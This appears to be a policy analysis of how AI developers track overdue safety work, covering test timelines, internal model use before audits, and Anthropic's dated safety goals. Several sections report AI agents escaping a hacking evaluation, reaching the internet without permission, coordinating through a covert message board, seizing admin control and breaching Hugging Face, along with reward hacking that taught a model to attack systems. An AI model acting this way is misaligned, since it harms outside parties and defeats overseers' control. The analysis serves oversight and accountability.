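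Some of the cut in testing time may be harmless, because a developer can reuse tests it built for earlier models. But by the Frontier Model Forum's estimates, less than a week could be too short for a model near a worrying level of capability. City AM also reported that some researchers thought OpenAI was no longer testing rigorously for risks such as biological weapons, and reusing tests wouldn't explain a loss of rigor.

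A developer could have no overdue evaluations and a closure rate of 100% while its tests got shorter with every model. To detect this, the developer would need to record how many days the testers had as well as whether they met the deadline.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to report how long their safety teams had to consider the results before deployment. A developer meets the minimum requirement by making some statement about this time and gets full credit for a rough number, such as a range of dates. The standard treats a few hours or days as a sign of a hurried approach. If a team runs tests for nine days and the model launches on the tenth, the team has only one day to interpret a surprising result, repeat the test and persuade an executive to delay the launch.

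British lawmakers asked Google to publish the exact testing timeline for each release and name the outside testers. Google replied that the UK's AI Security Institute and others had tested Gemini 2.5, but the statement Nolan quotes doesn't include how many days the testing took.

Developers aren't always to blame when an outside test is late or missing. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, someone writing for METR said in 2024 that the organisation could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice for all the leading developers, but thought that developers' willingness to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck. If a developer recorded when it gave an evaluator access and when the evaluator reported, readers could see which of them caused a delay.

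### Internal use before the audit

Developers typically use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, partly to test them, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). A later revision of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that appear to have had such a period of internal use.

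In February 2026, Anthropic set a safety goal of carrying out alignment assessments, which are audits of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It promised to audit a public model before release if the model was significantly more capable than those in its previous risk report. For internal models that might pose notable new risks, it promised an audit "within a reasonable period of time" after their use began. These included any significantly more capable model that Anthropic was using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

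According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior official, "can (and usually will)" approve temporary internal use before the audit is complete. Anthropic then had to finish the audit and seek a second approval within a reasonable period. It said its risk reports would examine these decisions.

This is close to a plant's approved deferral, with a named person who takes responsibility for the delay. But API's inspection code requires a new due date with each deferral, and Anthropic's goal set none for the audit, so nobody can say exactly when a temporary approval has gone on too long. In the same goal, Anthropic did give itself 90 days to update the public version of Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

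Suppose employees start using a model on 1 May, the company completes its audit on 20 June, and the public gets the model on 1 July. The system card would truthfully report an audit finished 11 days before release. But employees would have used the model without a completed audit for 50 of the 61 days before release. If the audit was due before employees started using the model, the unprotected share would be 82%. The overdue count would still be zero, because the officer approved the early use.

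There is a decent case for allowing some early use, because employees often discover problems by working with a model, and an audit of an early version may not hold for the later one that customers get. But internal use can be riskier than public use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that employees often have "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request. Employees may also be able to change a model's instructions and connect it to other tools. The case for early use is weakest for models doing large-scale autonomous research, which Anthropic's rule covered explicitly, because they could do damage before auditors find a problem.

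Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October 2026, saying it wanted to think about which goals were most effective for alignment. It committed to keep updating the public constitution within 90 days. Anthropic didn't state in the retirement notice whether the rule on temporary internal use still applies.

The start of internal use is the hardest date in this record for outsiders to see. Companies announce public releases, but internal use may begin with a few researchers and spread to other teams over several weeks, so even the company may need to decide which day counts. A model that never leaves the company may have no system card. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says it is unclear whether developers assess internal systems in the same way as public ones.

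Reports on internal use can come out months after that use begins. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and includes internal models only if it thinks they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, according to GovAI. If staff begin using such a model the day after a report, the public may wait six months to read about it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) compares adding a section on internal models to each system card with publishing a separate report every few months. The separate report is more work, but it would include models that have no public release and therefore no system card.

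Outside reviewers think OpenAI has a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before employees use a model widely, rather than afterwards. The recommendation gives no dates, so it can't be used to calculate a delay in days.

### When lateness matters

Google said it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. This is plausible, and if so, the 22-day gap was a delay in publishing the model card, not in testing. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, raised the worse possibility at the time that companies might not be running basic safety tests. A model card that gave test dates would settle the question.

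Late publication is a problem even when the tests were done on time. Outside experts can't look for gaps in the testing until they see the report, and by then many people may be relying on the model. The problem is worse if the developer lets anyone download the model, because it can't recall the copies. But the public still learns more from a late report on a thorough test than from a punctual report on a poor one.

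Anthropic reported in its 2024 review that some of the evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated the models was low. In the LessWrong comments, an employee who worked on stress-testing the company's alignment work wrote that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were so far below the danger thresholds that better testing was unlikely to change the conclusion. The poor measurement was a more serious fault than the three-day delay, but a count of overdue evaluations would have recorded only the delay.

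OpenAI published the card for GPT-5.3-Codex on time, alongside the model in February 2026, but the model's safeguards were disputed. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, and that the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the card to clarify what it meant. No safeguard was overdue if OpenAI was right, but if the Midas Project was right, the safeguards were overdue from the day of release and a count that relied on the card's interpretation would miss them.

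How much a delay matters also depends on the model and how it is used. Anthropic's three-day delay was probably harmless because its models were far from the thresholds. The same delay would matter much more for a model that was close to a threshold and already doing research on its own inside the company.

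## Were known problems left open before the 2026 AI agent breaches?

A developer may test on time, find a problem, and still leave it open. The best-documented case so far is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets. AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task on their own) got out of an isolated test environment at OpenAI and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability.

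OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the times of the main events, often to the minute. Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also studied the breach, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Their review therefore doesn't cover the warnings in May and June, which are known mainly from OpenAI's own account.

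### Warnings from May to July

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an internal software service as a message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
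| 5 July | The service had crashed, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about; hacking evaluations restarted on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The security tool raised another alert | Responders began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours later |

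Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, no more than about a day after the evaluations restarted. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. By then, about 46 days had passed since OpenAI's team first saw agents on the internet, 14 since the June alert and 6 since the crash. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible and told the public the next day.

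One OpenAI team knew in late May that the company's models were getting out, but the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents apparently didn't. OpenAI says those leaders were still unaware on 5 and 6 July of the message board and of what the messages between agents meant, although responders had identified the board on 27 June. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concluded more broadly that OpenAI "knew in late May".

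OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* said more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. A program scanning a network isn't very surprising during a hacking test, and OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts its staff dismissed correctly. But the responders in June recognized that the alert was real, worked out roughly what the agents were doing, and let the evaluation continue.

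### Where each warning ended up

An unresolved warning can be in one of four states: never recorded as a safety action, recorded without an owner or a due date, overdue, or closed too early.

OpenAI probably never recorded the May observation as an action. Its account of that month mentions no repair, owner or deadline, and an action assigned to the security team would probably have reached the team's leaders within six weeks. Or someone may have noted the problem without assigning it to anyone. The messages may not have looked like a fault at first, because OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents, and the agents set up the message board with login details that the company had given them. The internet access is harder to explain this way, because it broke a rule.

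Someone investigated the June alert but closed it too early, so a system that tracked only alerts would have shown it as handled. OpenAI doesn't describe any follow-up task to remove the message board or to find out what else the agents could reach.

The July repair is harder to judge. By 6 July, OpenAI had removed the shared login details from new work, blocked the vulnerable routes and told the service's maker about the flaw. Three attempts to reach outside addresses that day failed. The agents then found a separate, previously unknown weakness. OpenAI closed the action properly if it was to fix the original flaw, but too early if it was to keep agents off the internet. Only a test that looked for new routes could have shown that it was too early.

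Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its models' hacking ability to first have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. OpenAI's agents took about a day to escape after the restart, so a supervised attempt of similar length would have had a fair chance of finding the second weakness.

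Some warnings were older and more general. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which reprints a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees told top executives, months before the breach, that they were worried OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra protections followed. The reporters saw the messages, but the employees are unnamed, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

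If the account is right, the executives refused the request, as Chevron's managers had refused the recommendations about their pipe. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned its training approach could lead to a hacking incident. The Stack also found that an OpenAI engineer, explaining at a conference on 1 July how the company isolates its agents, had said that models might become overzealous and try to take control of the machines they run on. OpenAI was clearly aware of the general danger, but a danger of that kind belongs in a hazard log and has no due date.

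### Would an overdue count have risen?

On the public evidence, none of these warnings was an overdue action, so a count of overdue actions would not have changed. The count could have made a difference only if OpenAI had logged the May observation and given it a deadline. The table shows what would have happened from 26 May under three illustrative repair limits.

| Repair limit | Due date | Overdue on 27 June | Overdue on 5 July |
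|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 June | 25 days | 33 days |
| 30 days | 25 June | 2 days | 10 days |
| 90 days | 24 August | Not overdue | Not overdue |

The result depends on how serious someone judged the problem to be in May. Under the shortest limit, the on-call staff in June could have seen that agents had reached the internet a month earlier and that nobody had fixed the problem. This is probably the best argument for a register in this case, since the people handling the second warning would have known about the first, whatever the total count was.

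The overdue count would also have been misleading in July. OpenAI's repairs on 5 and 6 July looked like a fix for the May problem, so a manager would probably have closed the old action then. The count would have returned to zero five days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

Counting the times agents got past a limit would have worked better than counting overdue actions. Such a count needs no due dates and resembles the Tier 3 indicators at process plants, which cover challenges to safety systems. It would have included three events in under six weeks: the observation in May, the alert in June and the crash in July. But it works only if someone reports each event, and BP's staff at Texas City often did not.

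Staff may be less willing to report problems if they think they could lose their jobs for it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 1 October OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the breach. They wrote in a joint letter that dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture" at the company and making colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not link the dismissals to the breach or to the staff members' contact with METR. It hasn't published its specific reasons, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The dismissals came after the warnings in May and June, so they can't explain what happened to those warnings. They could still discourage future warnings, even if OpenAI's reasons were good, because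 colleagues who don't know the reasons may guess at them.

### OpenAI's plan of action

OpenAI published its plan on 26 August, in the same document as the calendar. The plan covers the security of its research systems, closer monitoring of models' reasoning, training models to behave better, and a clearer process for responding to incidents. It has 34 numbered items, none of which has a completion date or a named person responsible.

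OpenAI had already made some of the changes, such as extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluations of its most advanced models. Many others were unfinished, such as a tool for halting evaluations across the company, which OpenAI said it "is developing". OpenAI may have dates and owners in its internal records. Without access to those, an outsider who returns to the plan in a year could find unfinished items but couldn't tell whether any were overdue.

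The plan's only numerical time limits apply to alerts. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. Teams that receive an urgent page are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reported that unresolved problems would pause the work automatically, which goes slightly further than the plan. OpenAI expects people to pause the work and was still building a system to stop evaluations when they don't respond.

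The 30-minute rule would have changed the outcome in June if that alert had been serious enough to page someone, because the responders had evidence that it was real and should have paused the evaluation. Every urgent alert now has a deadline, so OpenAI could publish the share for which staff resolved the problem or paused the activity within half an hour. That figure would leave out anything the monitors missed.

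OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI tested it on an incident it had already studied closely. In late September OpenAI disclosed that new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from reaching the internet, DT Next reports. It then paused training of its most advanced models. Because the August plan has no dates, outsiders cannot tell whether the failure involved protections OpenAI thought it had finished or ones it was still building.

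Some safety actions marked as closed after the breach also needed correcting. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the family of models behind the attack had shut down. OpenAI later found another version of the model still running and shut it down on 29 July. The risk may have been small, since OpenAI's incident report describes that version as low-traffic. Still, the action had looked complete for six days, so a count of overdue actions would have missed the problem, while checking the reported shutdown against evidence would have reopened the action.

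### Anthropic's backlog in spring 2026

Anthropic's backlog of known problems was growing before it disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. In three cases, while an outside organisation was testing its models' hacking ability, the models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because someone had left internet access open in the test environment. In its post of 31 August, Anthropic also describes problems with its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. A flawed environment can teach a model to earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

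Anthropic used automated monitors to flag flawed training environments and people to judge the flags. By spring 2026 it was creating environments faster than it could check them, and problems were piling up faster than staff could fix or remove them. In April it began a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments used in its main training. Staff flagged more than 10% of those environments during the freeze, and Anthropic allowed each flagged one back only after it was repaired.

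This is the closest thing in the 2026 cases to a rising backlog causing a company to stop and catch up. The number of unresolved flags must have risen, because staff weren't keeping up with them. Anthropic doesn't say whether the repairs had due dates, so it isn't clear whether an overdue count would have risen too.

The freeze didn't fix everything. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and that flawed environments had stayed in training too long. Each wrong dismissal closed an action too early and made the backlog look smaller than it was. The company is tightening its rules for dismissing flags.

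Anthropic suspects that these flaws contributed to the incidents, but this is uncertain. To test the idea, it trained a model on 80 real environments known to be vulnerable to reward hacking, then ran it through simulated versions of recent incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment makes it plausible that flawed environments can teach dangerous habits, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of the few that slip through among many sound ones.

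The direct cause of the incidents was in an area Anthropic wasn't watching closely. In April, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. Anthropic says this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, and that staff generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records afterwards. If nobody had listed "monitor outside tests as they happen" as a task, the company could have finished every task on its list and still had the incidents.

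Anthropic's review of its internal evaluations found faults in how staff had set up several test environments. Models had exploited these faults, though without compromising anything outside. At the end of August, the company was still working on repairs and had given no completion date. It also kept some high-risk training environments paused until someone could review them by hand. Pausing them is safer than setting a deadline, because a review can run months late without exposing anyone.

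### Warnings and weaknesses that developers set aside

Not every reported weakness leads to a repair. The person handling a report may decide, sometimes correctly, that the model is behaving as intended, that no repair is possible, or that the report is mistaken. OpenAI observes that people often want a capable agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to distinguish cleverness from cheating during training. A reviewer may therefore be right to mark one shortcut as intended but wrong to do the same for another.

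Developers also leave some protections off on purpose, as OpenAI did in its hacking evaluation and Anthropic does in its own, because filters would hide what the model can do. That is a sound reason, and a filter left off for it isn't an overdue fix. But the decision makes the isolation of the test environment more important, so a register should list it as an accepted risk.

Most of the public examples are of companies that were slow or reluctant to accept a report. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI initially objected to their approach, and its chief information security officer wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone so far to prove their point, DT Next reports. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. His objection was to how they had shown the weakness, so it doesn't cast doubt on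 whether the weakness was real.

In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private chats on a compromised device. Its analyst Patrick Wardle said the report stalled in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted people he knew there, who were responsive. OpenAI fixed the flaw by the end of the month. Under a 30-day limit, the register could have recorded the fix as on time without showing that it had depended on personal contacts. Tracking the time from a report's arrival to the appointment of an owner would have revealed the problem.

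OpenAI says it acted immediately on flaws outside researchers reported. The researchers' accounts are hard to reconcile with that, though both could be true if the company measured its response time from when the report reached the right team. These were ordinary software flaws, and developers may treat weaknesses in a model's behaviour differently.

Anthropic's wrongly dismissed flags are the clearest example of how rejecting findings can go wrong. The company found these mistakes by rechecking its reviewers' decisions. A developer that checks only its repairs would miss such mistakes, so developers should include rejected findings in the sample that an independent person reviews, and record the reason for each rejection.

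### Why more searching lengthens the list

The number of known weaknesses depends on how many exist and on how hard people look. Suppose a model has 50 weaknesses, and each attempt by a tester has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing any particular one. After $n$ attempts, the expected number that testers have found is

$$50 \times \left(1 - 0.999^{n}\right)$$

With the same model, they find about 5 of the 50 in 100 attempts, about 32 in 1,000, and almost all of them in 10,000.

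The search for flaws was once limited by how many skilled people a developer could attract. In 2025 Anthropic and HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, invited people to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its new protective filters, as described in HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Automated searching has removed much of that limit, at least for ordinary software. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview finds security flaws faster than people can verify and repair them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. Several companies using the model said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, flagged 2,000 flaws, 400 of them of high or critical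 severity.

An automated search for weaknesses in an AI model is likely to have a similar effect, because a program can try thousands of variations on an attack. An invented example shows how this can make a careful developer look worse. Two developers have identical models with 1,000 weaknesses. Each can repair 20 a month and sets a one-month deadline for each repair. One uses human testers, who find 15 weaknesses a month, and the other uses automated testers, which find 150. After three months, the figures are as follows.

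| | Human testers | Automated testers |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses found | 45 | 450 |
| Repaired | 45 | 60 |
| Known and still open | 0 | 390 |
| Overdue | 0 | 240 |
| Still in the model, known or not | 955 | 940 |

The developer with 240 overdue repairs has the slightly safer model. Its advantage is larger than it appears in the table, because its engineers can choose the worst 20 of 150 weaknesses to repair each month, while the other developer's engineers repair whatever their testers find. The advantage could disappear if someone stole the list of open weaknesses.

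A long list of known problems is not always a sign of good testing. Anthropic's flags in spring 2026 came partly from better monitoring, but the company was also producing environments faster than it could check them, and the right response was to slow down. To help tell whether a list is growing because of wider testing or a weaker model, a developer can run the same set of attacks on each new model and record how many succeed. If that number holds steady while the list grows, the extra findings probably come from wider testing. If it rises, the new model is weaker against those attacks than the old one.

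## What does a public record of postponed safeguard work show?

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, along with a log of changes and an archive of former goals. Unlike OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face breach, these goals have dates. The roadmap is short, and several of its goals are for research or policy papers rather than safeguards. But because the goals are dated, an outsider can count how many were overdue on a given day under several rules for what counts as overdue.

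### From requirements to goals

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required safeguards once a model became capable enough to need them, rather than by calendar dates. Anthropic called each set of protections an AI Safety Level. In May 2025 it activated the third level, mainly to stop people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced much of this with public goals. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had acted more slowly than it hoped. It also thought one company might be unable to build the protections it had in mind for later levels. A RAND report had described the strongest standard for protecting model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have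 undermined the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic's new goals are "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The company has dropped its earlier promise to pause and set no consequence for missing a goal, although GovAI notes that it accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. It still has some fixed duties, such as keeping the third-level protections.

Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious just because it can't meet it. It redacts parts of the public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. Its full-time employees, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body) get the full text.

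### The twelve goals

The table lists every goal in the roadmap and its archive up to 24 November 2026. "Moonshots" is Anthropic's name for ambitious, possibly unconventional security research projects.

| Goal | First date | Latest date | Changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch the moonshots | 1 April 2026 | Same | Two specific projects replaced it | Log entry of 2 April: two projects under way |
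| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Same | Anthropic decided on 5 May not to set a follow-on goal | Finished 29 March |
| Moonshot on extreme security, Phase 1 | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | New date on 5 May | "Broadly achieved" |
| Moonshot on tracing outputs to a model's weights | 30 September 2026 | Same | New name on 19 October | "Broadly achieved" in full |
| Roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Same | None | Framework out on 10 June, goal closed on 8 July |
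| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Same | New wording on 10 July | Anthropic retired it on 19 October, with part of it less thorough than intended |
| Internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Same | None | Finished 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Same | None | Open |
| Central records of AI development, or "eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | Same | None | Open |
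| Security improvements across the board | 1 July 2027 | Same | Two new areas on 19 October | Open |
| Proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Same | None | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Same | None | Open |

Anthropic set the two specific moonshots on 2 April, the last two goals on 19 October, and the rest in February. The archive has only one version of the policymaker goal, dated 1 July 2026, so its date never changed. Anthropic moved only Phase 1 to a later date.

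Phase 1 was the first stage of a project to find out how Anthropic's most important work would run under extreme security, including on isolated networks. Anthropic had to list the components it would need and make a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines by 15 May. Ten days before that deadline, the company postponed it by 138 days, to 30 September. It wanted to use the Phase 1 resources for its "across the board" goal, a long list of smaller security improvements.

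### One record, several counts

On 16 May, the day after Phase 1's first due date, none of the eight open goals was past its current date, but one was past its original date. The two plants with uninspected vessels differed in the same way, except that Anthropic published the old date, the new one and the reason for the change.

Later in the year, the count also depended on when Anthropic updated the page.

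| Day in 2026 | Past current date, going by the log that day | Past first date, going by the log that day | Past current date, going by when the work ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 July | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 October | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 24 November | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for stricter regulation, on 10 June, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. Only on 8 July did it write in the log that it considered the framework to meet the policymaker goal, so on 5 July the goal seemed to be four days late.

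On 10 October the latest entry in the log was from 29 July. Both moonshots and the Constitution goal were past their due dates, with no news of any of them. On 19 October Anthropic closed all three. The archive now lists 30 September, the moonshots' due date, as the day Anthropic completed them. If that is right, only the Constitution goal was overdue on 10 October.

Six of the twelve goals had reached their due dates by 24 November. Anthropic finished the work on five of the six by their current due dates, if given the benefit of the doubt over one day in April, and on four by their original due dates. The log's closing entries all came 1 to 19 days after the due date, so by that measure Anthropic met none.

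The last result is unfair to Anthropic, since a company can finish work on time and write it up a week later. The data-retention report shows how much the choice of completion date matters. Anthropic finished the report on 29 March and logged it on 2 April. In the archive, it lists 5 May as the day it completed the whole goal, including deciding what to do next. The goal was due on 1 April, so it was three days early, one day late or 34 days late, depending on the date used.

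But outsiders can often check only the log date. The policymaker framework was a public document with its own date. The data-retention report and the moonshot prototypes are internal, so readers have to accept the completion dates Anthropic gives. A company that wanted outsiders to be able to check its punctuality could log each completion the same day, with almost no effort.

The page also gave the wrong date for Phase 1 for a while. A copy from 7 June has 15 September, which Anthropic corrected to 30 September on 29 July. The log entry of 5 May had the right date, so a reader could have worked out which was correct. If the main text had not been corrected, anyone relying on it alone would have counted the goal as overdue two weeks early.

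### "Broadly achieved"

Anthropic decides whether it has met its own goals. On Phase 1, it wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". It had made the inventory, built prototype environments and run work in them to see how much they would reduce productivity. It had mostly set aside physical security controls "in favor of other work".

Whether that meets the goal depends on whether one judges the dated task or the whole project. The dated task was only the inventory and the estimates, and Anthropic seems to have done more than that. But the project description included simulating physical controls, so anyone assessing the whole project would have to call it incomplete. The archive lists the status only as "Completed September 30, 2026", so a reader who looks only at the status misses this qualification.

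The red-teaming goal is easier to assess. In February, Anthropic said its internal method must find at least as much as the outside participants in its reward programme. It later reported that its automated attacker matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, but other people can dispute the details once it publishes them.

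The Constitution goal is harder to mark than either, because it contained several promises. The roadmap now describes the whole goal as retired, which covers four different results:

- Anthropic kept the public version of the Constitution up to date.
- It used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its alignment assessments, and published evidence from it in all its recent system cards.
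- It tested its arguments about alignment on models that it had deliberately made to misbehave, but not as extensively as it had intended.
- It checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped checking routinely.

Stopping the data checks may have been sensible, because running two checks that always find the same problems wastes effort. But a check can also find nothing because it is too weak, and the log entry doesn't show whether that was the case here. Anthropic could find out by hiding a few known violations in the sample and seeing whether the process caught them.

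In February Anthropic also stated how confident it was of meeting its goals. For the alignment assessments in the Constitution goal, it had high confidence in the work that didn't involve interpretability and moderate confidence in the work that did. It was moderately confident about keeping the Constitution up to date and checking the training data. The tests on misbehaving models, which fell short, seem to belong to the high-confidence work. It had only moderate confidence in the red-teaming goal, which it finished 87 days early. Two goals are too few to judge how well the company forecasts its own work, but readers will eventually be able to judge if it keeps publishing these estimates.

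The log also contains a change that affected a deadline without moving the goal's target date. Anthropic had promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of changing the version it uses internally. In July it changed the start of the 90 days to the day it begins using a model trained on the new version. If it revised the document on 1 March and staff first used such a model on 1 June, the public update would be due by 30 May under the old wording and by 30 August under the new wording.

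Anthropic called this a clarification. The change makes sense, because the public learns little about how Claude behaves from a draft that hasn't yet shaped any model in use. Still, the new wording can add months to the time allowed, and a count based on target dates would not show the extra time because the target stayed at 1 October.

### The case for moving a date

When Anthropic postponed Phase 1, it argued that the smaller security improvements would do more for safety than finishing an inventory on time. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one or two years. The argument is reasonable. Phase 1 was a study, so delaying it didn't remove any existing protection. An engineer fixing a known weakness in May is probably more useful than one estimating the cost of a network the company may never build. A rule against moving any date would have forced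 Anthropic to do the less valuable work first or miss the date.

The postponement also meets several of the conditions that API 510 sets for deferring an inspection. Anthropic made the decision before the date passed, wrote down the reason and set a new date, which it appears to have met. It did not name the person who approved the change or publish an assessment of the delay's risks. A plant would need both signed approval and a risk assessment.

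Outsiders can't check whether the exchange was worth it. Anthropic said in May that it expected significant progress on the broader goal within a few months, but the log doesn't measure that progress, and its only later entry on the goal adds two areas of work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company said in November it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That suggests a lot of work, but it doesn't show how serious the fixed issues were, how many others are still open, or how many Anthropic would have fixed without the resources it moved in May.

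Some of the isolation work has since gone ahead. Anthropic wrote in October that it planned to run models in isolated environments soon, and by the end of November it had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It isn't clear whether finishing Phase 1 in May would have led Anthropic to set up those clusters sooner. If so, the delay had more serious consequences than it appears from the May entry.

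The argument for the February policy change is broader. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the new policy's development, has defended it at length. One of the company's arguments is that the fixed requirements distorted its judgement of risk. Declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have triggered very burdensome protections or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Similarly, if any thin reading shut a whole plant for a year, inspectors would be under pressure to measure again until the wall looked thick enough.

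Fixed requirements can also lead people to prioritize the safeguard named in the rule over others that matter more. If a company can change a goal, it can correct a poor choice, provided it is honest about why it made the change.

GovAI's researchers were at first rather negative about Anthropic's new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They concluded that being open about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. They also thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused under the old policy, which had an escape clause. If so, a count of overdue requirements under that policy would have looked strict but had little effect.

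### Goals that can change

Critics reply that a goal the company can revise doesn't bind it. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy a plan of action and argues that nothing in it is a commitment. He also writes that if Anthropic can't trust its own judgement when measuring the abilities that would trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed, though gracefully.

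An earlier episode lends this criticism some support. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. When it reached the third in May 2025, it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests that the promise included, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Because the company changed its rules seven months before the promise fell due, the promise would not have appeared in any count of overdue work. The policy's main version history didn't mention the removal, which appeared only in a marked-up document linked from the same page.

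The roadmap handles changes much better than that. A reader can see in a few minutes that Phase 1 moved and why. This answers the complaint that the company can drop promises quietly, but not the broader complaint that it can drop them at all. GovAI's researchers made the related criticism that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. They suggested that it could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its goals. With such a minimum, Anthropic could still have moved people from Phase 1 to other security work in May, but moving them to product work would have been harder.

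Anthropic's record is partial evidence of whether it acts on safety when it isn't bound to. In October, Nathan Calvin gave several reasons for doubting the company, including that it had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly decisions, including delaying a model, Mythos. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that these decisions were expensive but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to make them.

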